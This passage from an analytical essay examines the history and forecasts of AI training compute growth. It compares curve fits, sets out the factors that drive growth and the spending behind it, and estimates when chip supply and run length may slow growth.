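Growth seems to have sped up well before 2010. It averaged 0.11 OOMs a year up to the late 1980s and 0.25 from then to the 2000s. If the models are independent of each other, the difference is between two and three standard errors, depending on whether the first group includes Theseus. That is suggestive, but the models could be grouped in many other ways, and a few of them strongly affect the estimates. The last figure in the table falls to 0.26 without two very large language models from 2007 and rises to 0.33 without a very small network from 2008.

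Poor archiving could also explain some of the apparent speed-up. Sevilla and colleagues point out that little-cited papers, which tend to describe small experiments, are easier to find if they are recent. If the small systems of the 1950s and 1960s are missing, the early average is too high and early growth looks too slow. If the true average for 1957 to 1966 was ten times lower, growth up to the late 1980s would be 0.15 OOMs a year instead of 0.11. For growth to reach 0.25, the recorded average would have to be about 5,000 times too high, which is hard to believe.

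The selection of notable models may also bias the fits. Sevilla and colleagues thought their criteria favoured large, recent systems and expected this to make their doubling times too long. Selection could also make doubling times too short, as with Epoch's cost criterion, which admits recent models for their size alone.

### Record-setting models

Looking only at record-setting models avoids part of the archiving problem, since large systems are less likely to be forgotten. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate lines to the records before and after 2009. Training compute doubled every 19.9 months across the ten earlier records (interval 14.4 to 30.4) and every 7.2 months across the next seven (interval 3.1 to 11.9). The intervals don't overlap, so growth among the records also sped up.

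The first of these lines ends at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the second starts at 6 × 10¹⁶, 200 times higher. Some of this apparent jump is probably ordinary growth in the time between the two lines. The second line's start, end and growth rate imply that it covers only about three and a half years, so it probably begins some time after 2009. The authors saw no jump in the data for all models.

Epoch's current list gives a considerably different history of the records. No model on it exceeded the training compute of the 1960 perceptron until NetTalk, a network that learned to pronounce English, in 1987. Twenty years later, the two language models mentioned above used 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, on 400 and 1,500 processors. Both used more compute than AlexNet in 2012, and the larger one held the record until 2013.

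| Records | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1960 to 1987 | 1.1× |
| 1987 to 2007 | 2.4× |
| 2007 to 2025 | 3.0× |
| 1987 to 2010, without the 2007 models | 1.9× |
| 2010 to 2025, without the 2007 models | 4.7× |

When the records include the two 2007 models, the main change comes around 1987, and growth is only a little faster after 2007 than before. Removing those models restores the familiar break around 2010. The date of the break therefore depends on two systems, which is a good reason not to date the change from records alone.

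### Three points and four curves

A simple example shows how much the candidate curves differ over the decades before 2010. Each curve is drawn, without a regression, exactly through three points on the 2022 trend lines: 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952, 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010 and 6 × 10²² in 2022. The kinked exponential has its break in 2010.

| Curve | Compute in 1987 (FLOP) | Growth in 2022 | Other consequences |
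|---|---|---|---|
| Kinked exponential | 10^10.4 | 5.1× a year | Constant growth on each side of 2010 |
| Hyperbola | 10^8.6 | 28× a year | Infinite compute in mid-2026 |
| Double exponential | 10^7.2 | 8.7× a year | Growth rate doubles every 14 years |
| Log-quadratic | 10^4.2 | 6.3× a year | Compute falls until about 1970 |

On the log-quadratic curve, training compute falls from 30,000 FLOP in 1952 to about 100 in 1970 and does not return to its 1952 level until the late 1980s.

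All four curves agree in 1952, 2010 and 2022, so models from around those years are of little help in choosing between them. The curves are furthest apart in the 1980s. The log-quadratic is furthest below the kink in 1981, by 6.4 orders of magnitude. The double exponential and the hyperbola are furthest below it in 1987 or 1988, by 3.2 and 1.8 orders of magnitude respectively. Unfortunately, the 1980s come just after the sparsest part of the record.

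Models from the late 1980s give mixed evidence for the kink. NetTalk fits the kinked curve well. Epoch's list has two versions of it from June 1987, both at 2.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and the curve gives 3 × 10¹⁰ for that month. But three other networks from those years used much less compute and are close to the hyperbola. Two from Carnegie Mellon and San Diego in 1986, including the one in the best-known paper on back-propagation, used 3.9 × 10⁸ and 6.7 × 10⁸ FLOP, and a speech recognition network from McGill in 1988 used 3.0 × 10⁸. ALVINN, a 1988 network that steered a vehicle, would be a useful addition, but it isn't on Epoch's current list, though Sevilla and colleagues cite it.

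The six estimates from 1986 to 1988 average 10^9.5 FLOP, about halfway between the values given by the kink and the hyperbola. This average has a standard error of 0.4 orders of magnitude, so it is clearly too high for the double exponential and far too high for the log-quadratic, at least when the curves pass through these three points.

### How much depends on the three points

The example uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for 2010, but the later trend line starts at 10¹⁵ FLOP. With the higher value, the hyperbola reaches infinity two years later, in mid-2028, and its growth rate in 2022 is half as high, at 14× a year.

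The starting point matters even more. The early trend line starts at 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952, but the nine models from 1957 to 1966 on Epoch's list average about 10^7.1 FLOP, ten times what the line gives for mid-1961, their average date. The last column below uses that average as the starting point. The figures are base-10 logarithms of compute in 1987, so 10.4 means about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

| Curve | 1952 and 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1952 and 10¹⁵ | 1961 and 10¹⁵ |
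|---|---|---|---|
| Kinked exponential | 10.4 | 10.8 | 11.2 |
| Hyperbola | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Double exponential | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Log-quadratic | 4.2 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The six models from the late 1980s average 9.5. When fitted to the original points, the kink and the hyperbola miss this average by about the same amount. When fitted to the points in the last column, the kink is too high by a factor of about 50, while the hyperbola and the double exponential are both within a factor of four. The middle decades can therefore distinguish these curves in principle, but which curve fits them best depends on how much compute a handful of systems used around 1960.

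Only the log-quadratic does badly with all three sets of points, and each time it is at least 900 times too low in 1987. A least-squares fit would miss by less, because it could spread the error over the whole record instead of passing exactly through the ends, but the low, or even negative, growth rate in the 1950s and 1960s would still need explaining.

### Growth after 2022

Data since 2022 provide another test because the 2022 trend lines were fitted without them. The three points describe typical notable models, so the fairest comparison is with growth among those models. Epoch AI found that these models' training compute grew 4.4× a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with an interval of 1.5× to 11.8×.

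The largest known training runs give a rough measure of the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Google's language model PaLM used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in April 2022. Grok 4 used 200 times as much 39 months later. The table shows what each curve through the original points implies for the same periods.

| Curve | Growth per year, February 2022 to May 2024 | Total growth, April 2022 to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
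| Kinked exponential | 5.1× | 200× |
| Log-quadratic | 6.6× | 500× |
| Double exponential | 10× | 2,300× |
| Hyperbola | about 125× | about 4 billion× |
| Estimated | 4.4× (typical models) | 200× (largest models) |

The hyperbola is clearly wrong. It reaches infinity at a date that has already passed. Even if that date is moved to 2028, training compute for the largest models would have had to grow about 340,000-fold between PaLM and Grok 4. The other three curves fall within the interval for typical models, which is too wide to distinguish between them.

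The largest models fit the kink almost perfectly, though partly by luck. Starting from Google's Minerva, which came out three months after PaLM and used slightly more compute, would give growth of 5.6× a year instead of 5.1×. The double exponential is still more than ten times too high, which is harder to attribute to the choice of models.

However, that result can't be assumed to apply to typical models. Given the slowdown around 2018, the frontier may have stopped accelerating while the average kept accelerating. In a separate study of what drives the growth, Epoch AI also finds the slower pace at the frontier, 4.2× a year since 2018 (3.7× to 4.6×).

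### How long the change could have taken

Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump around 2010, so the natural candidates are a kink and a bend. If the change was a kink, their lines suggest that it came before 2010. The line for 2010 to 2022, extended backwards, meets the early line in about 2008. The lines that divide the record at 2012 also meet in about 2008. Because the published endpoints are rounded, this date could be off by a year or so, and noise in the data adds further uncertainty.

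A bend would have started earlier, so it should be visible in growth during the 2000s. The next table gives the expected growth between the average model of the 1990s and that of the 2000s, for transitions of different widths. In each case, growth is 0.17 OOMs a year before the change, which matches the early trend line, and averages 0.67 from 2010 to 2025, which matches Epoch's rate of 4.7× a year for notable models. The calculation assumes that models are spread evenly over each decade.

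| Transition | Expected growth, 1990s to 2000s (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|
| Kink in 2010 | 0.17 |
| Kink in 2005 | 0.23 |
| 10-year bend centred on 2010 | 0.18 |
| 20-year bend | 0.22 |
| 30-year bend | 0.29 |
| 40-year bend | 0.35 |
| 50-year bend | 0.40 |

Training compute in Epoch AI's list grew by an estimated 0.29 OOMs a year, with a standard error of about 0.05. A bend from 1995 to 2025 matches this estimate best. Bends lasting 10 to 50 years are all within about two standard errors of it, and a kink in 2010 is just outside that range. Excluding the two language models from 2007 lowers the estimate to 0.26, which puts the kink within range and makes a 50-year bend unlikely.

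The early record therefore puts a loose upper limit of roughly 40 to 50 years on the length of the transition. Growth didn't accelerate at an even pace from the 1950s to the present, which agrees with the failure of the log-quadratic. But the data are consistent with a transition that took most of three decades, and among typical models such a transition could still have been under way in the 2020s.

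Fits to the whole record since 1950 give no useful lower limit on the width of the bend. A kink in 2005 predicts about the same growth as a 20-year bend centred on 2010, so an analyst can get almost any width by choosing the date, or almost any date by choosing the width. Even with the date fixed at 2010, the growth predicted by a kink and by a ten-year bend differs by only 0.01 OOMs a year. Distinguishing them would take compute estimates for about 3,500 models from the 1990s and 2000s, and Epoch has 39.

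## What makes the growth rate change

The compute of a training run is a product of four factors:

compute = chip speed × number of chips × training time × utilisation

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates of the four factors, in OOMs a year, add up to the growth rate of compute. Compute's growth rate can therefore change only if the growth rate of at least one factor changes.

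For example, the image-recognition network AlexNet trained on two chips for about five and a half days. For Xception, a Google image-recognition network from a few years later, OpenAI lists 60 chips running for 30 days. By its figures, Xception used 30 times as many chips, each 5.4 times as fast, for about 5.5 times as long, which multiplies to nearly 900 times as much compute. In logarithms, that is 1.48 + 0.73 + 0.74 = 2.95 OOMs, so half of the increase came from using more chips and a quarter each from faster chips and longer training. OpenAI assumed a utilisation of one third for both networks, so the comparison can't show whether utilisation improved.

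Epoch AI has estimated the growth of three of the factors for frontier models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year (80 per cent interval) | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41× (1.36× to 1.48×) | 0.15 |
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50× to 1.91×) | 0.23 |
| Training time | 1.53× (1.37× to 1.71×) | 0.18 |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | 0.56 |

The product of the three growth rates is lower than the 4.2× a year that Epoch measures directly, because developers disclose different factors for different models. Among models with figures for all three factors, the product is 4.3× a year. Utilisation also seems to grow by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch has utilisation figures for only 22 models and left it out of the product.

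The share of growth due to each factor is less certain than the total growth. The number of chips accounts for 40 per cent of the growth among the ten largest models, but 48 per cent among the five largest. According to Epoch AI, training time for frontier language models has grown by 1.4× a year since 2020, slightly slower than the rate in the table.

There is little data from before the mid-2010s for separating the causes of growth in training compute. OpenAI found that many older papers left out details of the computers they used. For most of the record, analysts can only subtract an assumed hardware trend from the compute trend and attribute the remainder to all other causes.

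### Growth in spending

Growth in training compute can also be divided into growth in dollars spent and growth in compute per dollar. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of 41 frontier training runs from the value the hardware lost during the run, plus energy. Costs grew 2.4× a year from 2016 (interval 2.0× to 2.9×), or 0.38 OOMs a year. Estimates based on cloud rental prices grew 2.5× a year. Without models trained on Google's TPUs, whose costs the researchers had to guess, growth was about 3× a year.

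Those models came out before 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5× a year, but gave no starting date or interval. This fits its other current figures. If compute grows 5× a year and costs grow 3.5×, the compute each dollar buys grows 1.43× a year, which is close to Epoch's separate estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023.

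The two cost figures probably cover different models, so the difference between them may not mean that spending growth has sped up. The newer one appears to be for frontier language models, whose compute has also grown faster than that of frontier models in general. Either way, spending accounts for most of the growth in compute, about 60 per cent using the older numbers and nearly 80 per cent using the newer ones.

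### The shape that each cause produces

Suppose that chips improve by 0.2 OOMs a year while budgets, training times and everything else stay flat for decades. If budgets then start to grow by 0.45 OOMs a year, compute growth immediately rises from 0.2 to 0.65 OOMs a year, which puts a kink in the trend. If budgets instead rise a hundredfold once and then level off, compute jumps by two OOMs and then keeps growing at its old rate.

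Gradual adoption produces a bend, as in the earlier example of research groups that switch at different dates. Growth can also slow once adoption is complete. If a new kind of chip makes training thirty times faster and spreads through the field over ten years, it adds about 0.15 OOMs a year during that time and nothing afterwards. Lower-precision arithmetic is a gain of this kind. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that it gave an eightfold improvement over roughly ten years, or 0.09 OOMs a year. This gain will end when developers can't reduce the precision any further.

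The usual argument for smooth acceleration is feedback, in which more compute produces better models and the revenue from those models buys more compute. This feedback causes acceleration only if the growth rate rises with the amount of compute. If developers reinvest so that the compute they add each year is a fixed multiple of what they already use, growth is a simple exponential. In a double exponential whose growth rate doubles every 14 years, each tenfold increase in compute raises the growth rate by 0.05 orders of magnitude per year.

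The financial part of this loop clearly exists. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, and that Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. These spending figures include the cost of serving users. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest labs plan to spend well beyond their current profits, so investors' expectations matter too.

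So far this feedback seems to have sustained exponential growth rather than accelerated it. Training compute for frontier language models is still growing about 5× a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 but has grown only 2.5× a year since 2024.

### Two exponential trends added together

Acceleration doesn't require feedback either. Suppose most of a field's total training compute grows by 0.2 OOMs a year, while a part that starts out tiny grows by 0.65. The total's growth rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by each part's share, so it rises as the faster-growing part becomes a larger share of the total.

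| Faster part's share of the total | Years before or after the two are equal | Growth of the total (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4 before | 0.20 |
| 10% | 2.1 before | 0.25 |
| 50% | – | 0.43 |
| 90% | 2.1 after | 0.61 |
| 99% | 4.4 after | 0.65 |

The ratio of the faster part to the slower one grows by 0.45 OOMs a year. For the faster part to go from a tenth of the total to nine tenths, this ratio has to rise from 1/9 to 9. That is an 81-fold increase, or 1.91 OOMs, and takes 4.2 years. On a chart covering seventy years, the transition occupies 6 per cent of the width and looks like a break, even though neither part's growth rate changed.

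The total differs most from a sharp kink when the two parts are equal, and even then it is only twice as high as the kinked line. If individual models scatter by one order of magnitude around the trend, detecting this difference would take at least 44 models from that year.

However, most charts of training compute show individual models rather than totals, and the same history can look quite different in them. If each group always publishes half of the models, the average logarithm of compute grows by a steady 0.425 OOMs a year. That growth speeds up only if the faster group publishes a growing share of the models. But the record for the largest model has a sharp kink on the day the faster group overtakes the slower one. If growth changes at a different time or more abruptly in a dataset of record-setting models than in one of typical models, that doesn't necessarily mean either dataset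 is wrong.

Adding exponentials together can only raise the total's growth rate over time, because the faster-growing part becomes a larger share of the total. A slowdown needs some other cause, such as a constraint that begins to limit growth.

### Why growth sped up around 2010

Before 2010, training compute grew roughly as fast as hardware improved, as we would expect if spending per training run barely grew. OpenAI also saw only a small effect from the AI winters, when funding for AI collapsed. This suggests that the field's funding had little influence on the size of a training run, and that cheaper computing drove most of the early growth. If budgets were flat and later began to rise, that would explain a kink in the growth trend.

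But the evidence is limited. A winter that halved the budget of a typical run would lower its compute by 0.3 OOMs, well within the error of OpenAI's early estimates. Epoch's larger list is nearly empty for the 1970s, when some of the funding cuts took place. A winter may also have reduced the number of notable systems rather than the compute each one used. The record is therefore evidence against very large swings in spending per run, but not against moderate ones.

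The other factors may not have stayed flat until 2010, either. Growth on Epoch's list averaged 0.11 OOMs a year up to the late 1980s and 0.25 from then to the 2000s. If hardware improved at the Moore's law rate of 0.15 throughout, the other factors together shrank by 0.04 OOMs a year in the first period and grew by 0.10 in the second. Missing records of small early systems could explain the decline, but the later growth would mean researchers had started using more machines, or using them for longer, well before deep learning became widespread.

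The switch to GPUs, the best-known explanation for the change around 2010, can explain a one-time jump in compute better than a lasting rise in its growth rate. Over twelve years, growing by 0.65 instead of 0.2 OOMs a year results in 250,000 times more compute, far more than anyone could gain by switching chips once. GPUs also didn't improve unusually fast after the switch. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) reports that their performance per dollar grew by 0.12 OOMs a year, which is slightly slower than Moore's law.

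The same study estimates that spending on a typical notable training run grew by 0.51 OOMs a year, from two cents in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022. It derived these costs by dividing estimated compute by the average price-performance of GPUs, so they are not independent evidence that spending drove the growth. Pricing the chips used for 48 of the models gave a similar rate of 0.44 OOMs a year, but this calculation also relied on the compute estimates. Still, even if the two-cent estimate is a hundred times too low, researchers in 2009 could have increased their training runs enormously without a large budget.

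Together these figures are good evidence that more chips and more money sustained the growth after 2010. What started it is less clear. GPUs and the success of deep networks are plausible triggers because they gave researchers a reason to spend more, and their adoption over several years would have changed the growth rate gradually. OpenAI's explanation combined limits on how much compute researchers could use with their willingness to pay for it, but OpenAI qualified this with "probably."

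### Why some models jumped in 2015 and 2016

Sevilla and colleagues attributed the apparent jump in late 2015 to bigger budgets for flagship projects. They suggested that publicity may have justified the cost of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, whereas OpenAI could earn back some of GPT-3's cost by selling access to it. This difference affects how compute grows over time, because a company that pays for publicity may raise its budget only once, while revenue can support continued growth.

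Costs after the jump are consistent with a one-off rise in spending. Epoch AI found that spending on large-scale models grew by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from late 2015, less than half the rate for all models. But it attributed most of that difference to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and it has since lowered its compute estimates for both.

Without them, the case for a jump depends heavily on GNMT, Google's translation system from 2016. OpenAI calculated about 2.5 petaflop/s-days from the reported GPUs and training time, then multiplied this by about 32 because the production version used far more data. The multiplier is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of a range from 10 to 100. The result, 79 petaflop/s-days or 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, is close to the figure in Epoch's current list. GNMT would have used five times as much compute as Xception even with a multiplier of 10, so the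 increase was large, but the estimate of its size is partly a guess.

Another explanation is technical. According to OpenAI, a bigger budget would have helped little until new training methods and hardware let researchers use more chips at once. One of these methods was architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate networks to find a good design. An early example trained 12,800 networks on 800 GPUs over four weeks. If such methods let companies use budgets they already had, compute could have jumped without companies suddenly becoming willing to spend more. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the companies' internal budgets, which Sevilla and colleagues didn't have.

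### Why the frontier slowed around 2018

Epoch AI suggests that growth at the frontier slowed because researchers had used up spare computing capacity. Early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale up quickly on modest GPU clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get. Epoch says it is "not confident in this explanation".

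The threshold is plausible. Xception was trained on 60 GPUs, and a 30-day run of 10²² FLOP would have needed about 1,400 of the same chips. The timing fits less well. The fitted slowdown begins in early 2018, but the largest models on Epoch's current list passed 2 × 10²² FLOP only in late 2019, when growth was fast. A shortage of large clusters could explain a pause in 2018 followed by fast growth, but a lasting slowdown would require clusters to keep growing more slowly afterwards.

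Sevilla and colleagues had already listed four possible reasons for slower growth among large-scale models between 2016 and 2022:

- The global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 pushed GPU prices in Germany and Austria up to three times the list price. This came too late to explain a change in 2018, and even a tripling of prices would cost only about 0.5 OOMs, once.
- Very large models don't fit on one chip, and dividing them among many takes specialised engineering. This is close to Epoch's explanation and could slow growth for years.
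- Budgets may have reached a limit. OpenAI discovered after training GPT-3 that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but it couldn't afford to train the model again. However, the costs of frontier training runs kept growing after 2018, so any limit was on the pace of spending rather than its level.
- Companies may have kept their largest models secret, in which case the slowdown is partly an illusion.

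Data on the four factors could help distinguish between these explanations. If large clusters were the obstacle, growth in the number of chips should have fallen around 2018. But Epoch AI's estimates go back only to 2017, too late to compare the two periods. They do suggest that chip speed played a part, because it grows by 1.6× a year if the analysis starts in 2017 and by 1.4× if it starts in 2018. Growth at the frontier may therefore have slowed partly because an unusually large improvement in chips had just ended.

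## What each description predicts about the next change

If training compute grows in eras, the best forecast is that today's rate, about 5× a year for frontier language models, will continue until the next break. The formula can't be used to predict when that break will come, so a forecaster who wants a date needs other evidence, starting with how often the growth rate has changed before.

### How often growth has broken

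If only the change around 2010 counts as a break, there has been one in the 74 years since 1952, which gives a chance of about 1.4 per cent a year. If the jump of late 2015 and the frontier slowdown of 2018 count, there have been two in the 17 years since the start of 2010, or about 12 per cent a year. The chance of a break before the end of 2030 is 5 per cent at the lower rate and 39 per cent at the higher.

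Even if everyone agreed on the number of breaks, one or two would be too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If breaks arrive at random, then at 90 per cent confidence, one in 74 years is consistent with an annual rate of 0.07 to 6.4 per cent, and two in 17 years with a rate of 2 to 37 per cent.

The higher rate is probably biased as well. Epoch's database has about fifteen times as many models from after 2010 as from before, and a search finds more breaks when it has more data, even if the true curve is smooth. The two counts also combine different groups of models, since the 2010 break concerns notable models in general and the 2018 slowdown concerns only the largest. A base rate also can't predict what kind of change will come next. Of the three proposed breaks, one sped growth up, one raised the level and one slowed growth.

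### A failed extrapolation

Extrapolating a trend from within one era fails once that era ends. In 2018 OpenAI reported that training compute had grown more than tenfold a year since 2012. Estimates at the time put the training compute of AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. If training compute had kept growing tenfold a year from there, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the extrapolation is about 2,500 times too high.

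The trend had looked well supported. It covered about 5.5 orders of magnitude of past growth, and the forecast needed only another 5.4.

A factor of about 300 in the error comes from the starting point, the compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero. With Epoch's present estimate of 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the same growth rate gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still eight times too high. The growth rate accounts for that remaining factor.

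Costs would have given some warning that the growth rate was about to become unaffordable, but the curve didn't include them. Sevilla and colleagues cited a rough cost of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero. If compute had grown by one OOM a year while performance per dollar improved by 0.12 OOM a year, a run in March 2023 would have cost about $2 trillion.

### Predicting the next era from earlier ones

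In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson tried to forecast a new era from the pattern of past ones. He described the history of world output as a series of exponential growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before and multiplied output by a few hundred before the next took over.

If these two regularities hold, a new mode could begin within a century or so, because industry has already multiplied output by about as much as the earlier modes did. Growth would speed up by the usual factor, and the world economy would double in days rather than years. Hanson regarded the evidence as weak because it rests on so few transitions.

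Training compute offers even less to extrapolate from. Compute grew by about ten orders of magnitude in the era before 2010 and has grown by about as much since, so by Hanson's reasoning a new era is due now. Growth rose from 0.2 to 0.65 OOMs a year at the 2010 break, a factor of 3.25. Repeating that factor gives 2.1 OOMs a year, or about 130-fold annual growth. But a single transition can't show that every era spans ten orders of magnitude or that growth speeds up by the same factor each time. Counting the 2018 slowdown as a second break makes prediction harder, because growth fell then and the two ratios have no pattern to extend.

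### Acceleration on a schedule

Under smooth acceleration, doubling times shrink every year by an amount that depends on the curve, so growth can change without a break. The next table illustrates this with four curves, which are not fitted to the data. All four grow by 0.7 OOMs a year in 2026, and the three accelerating curves also grow by 0.2 OOMs a year in 1981.

| Curve | Doubling time in 2026 | In 2031 | In 2036 | Compute in 2031, relative to steady growth | In 2036 |
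|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 5.2 months | 5.2 months | 5.2 months | 1× | 1× |
| Log-quadratic | 5.2 months | 4.8 months | 4.5 months | 1.4× | 3.6× |
| Double exponential | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 3.9 months | 1.8× | 12× |
| Hyperbola | 5.2 months | 3.7 months | 2.3 months | 4× | about 1,700× |

After five years, the log-quadratic and the double exponential are less than a factor of two above steady growth, which is within the error of even a good compute estimate. The hyperbola separates sooner because it reaches infinity in 2044. (The hyperbola through the 2022 trend lines reached infinity in mid-2026, so its forecast has already failed.)

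Such curves have respectable precedents. Nagy and colleagues found that none of their six measures of information technology followed a simple exponential, though a kinked curve fitted about as well as a smooth one. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer proposed that the growth rate of world population rises with its size, because more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), fitted a related curve with random shocks to estimates of world output over about 12,000 years. The median date at which output became infinite in the model was 2047, which Roodman didn't take literally.

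Hanson described much the same economic history as a series of separate growth modes, so the choice between eras and smooth acceleration also arises in economics. The early data are weak in both fields. Estimates of economic output before about 1800 depend largely on guesses about population and living standards, yet they strongly affect the shape of a curve that covers thousands of years. The few systems from around 1960 have a similar effect on the curve for training compute.

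The other problem is that these curves, like the hyperbola for world population, can't slow down. The growth of world output hasn't sped up since about the 1970s. Kremer's mechanism stopped working when richer families began to have fewer children, and no one could have predicted when that would happen from the earlier population figures.

### What feedback would have to do

For training compute, the counterpart of Kremer's mechanism is the feedback from compute to revenue and back. How strong does it have to be?

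Suppose developers spend a fixed share of their revenue on compute, and a fixed share of that compute goes into the largest run. If performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, revenue must grow about 3.4× a year for compute to grow 5× a year. At that pace, revenue grows 5.7-fold in the time compute grows tenfold. Compute growth therefore stays exponential if ten times the compute brings in 5.7 times the revenue, accelerates if it brings in more, and slows if it brings in less.

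Anthropic's recent growth looks like the stronger kind. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the company's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion by May 2026, up from $9 billion at the start of the year. Its spending on compute was set to double, from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

But some of that money went to renting Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for itself. Such a deal speeds up one developer's growth by taking chips from another. For the field as a whole to accelerate, the money has to reach chip factories and power plants, where growth has been steadier. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has grown about 70 per cent a year.

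According to Epoch AI, once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they can keep their training compute growing 4× a year only if the world's capital spending on AI more than doubles annually. That spending would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion by 2030, or roughly 7 per cent of present world output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Smooth acceleration would require even more spending, since this amount would only keep the growth rate constant.

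### How long a training run can last

Some possible causes of a slowdown can be roughly dated, even though neither curve shows when one will happen. One is a limit on the length of training runs. Runs have grown about 1.4× longer each year, and Epoch AI estimates that those longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

Training runs have a best length because a developer who wants a model by a certain date can either start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and methods. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35× a year, so each month of training is 4.05 times as productive if the run starts a year later. A run of *L* years therefore achieves results in proportion to *L* × 4.05^(−*L*), which is largest when *L* is 1/ln(4.05), or 0.715 years (8.6 months).

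On present trends, training runs would reach this length in May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, and Epoch thinks they can add new chips during a run. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the best run length, to below six months if algorithms improved sixfold a year.

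### Longer lead times

Larger computing projects also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI set out the stages in 2025.

| A developer's investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
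| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times slow growth because investors expand in steps, waiting to see whether each one earns a return, rather than committing a thousand times as much money at once. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

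In that analysis, OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2× a year, so a tenfold increase took 2.9 years. If the next tenfold increase takes 3.9 years and the one after takes 4.9, growth slows to 1.8× and then 1.6× a year, with no single date at which it changes.

So far this slowdown hasn't appeared. In testimony reported by Epoch AI, OpenAI's president put the company's 2026 compute budget at $50 billion, three times the previous year's. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. Growth may slow over the next few years. Epoch AI puts the largest known site at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site is larger by then, the record will have grown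 about 2.2× a year from November 2026.

### How long chips can keep up

New chip capacity has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, while training compute has grown 5×. The largest run must therefore use a rising share of the world's chips, and how long that can continue depends on the share it starts with.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, a three-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's, needs about 320,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025, if chips take three months to install. A run of this size starting then would have used 2 per cent of the world's AI compute.

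Suppose a single run can never use more than a quarter of the world's AI compute. Even reaching a quarter would require one developer to control half of that compute and devote half of its own to one model. The number of years until the limit is log(ceiling / starting share) / log(yearly growth factor of the share). If capacity grows 2.5× a year and runs stay the same length, the share doubles every year, so the gap can last log(12.5)/log(2), or 3.6 years, until the middle of 2029.

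| Starting share of world capacity | Years until a quarter, if runs stay the same length | If runs lengthen 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| 2% | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 4.5 |

Longer runs help because they need fewer chips at any one time, but they can't keep lengthening for seven years if the nine-month maximum is real. If the true starting share is twice the estimate, the limit comes only a year sooner, assuming runs stay the same length.

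The growth rate of capacity is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity, as opposed to additions, has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. If that continued and training runs stayed the same length, a 2 per cent share would last six years. But total capacity can't keep growing 3.3× a year if additions keep growing only 2.5×. Epoch AI also sees hints that additions have slowed further, though these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

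A developer may reach a limit before the world does. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the same run would have taken 19 per cent of its compute. If its compute keeps growing 4× a year and its largest run grows 5×, that share reaches half in a little over four years. OpenAI and Anthropic are also using up the world's supply. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20 per cent of world compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80 per cent within five.

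These calculations all give roughly 2029 to 2031 as the time when growth in training compute would have to slow towards the growth rate of chip capacity, though not necessarily stop.

### Money, and limits that developers choose

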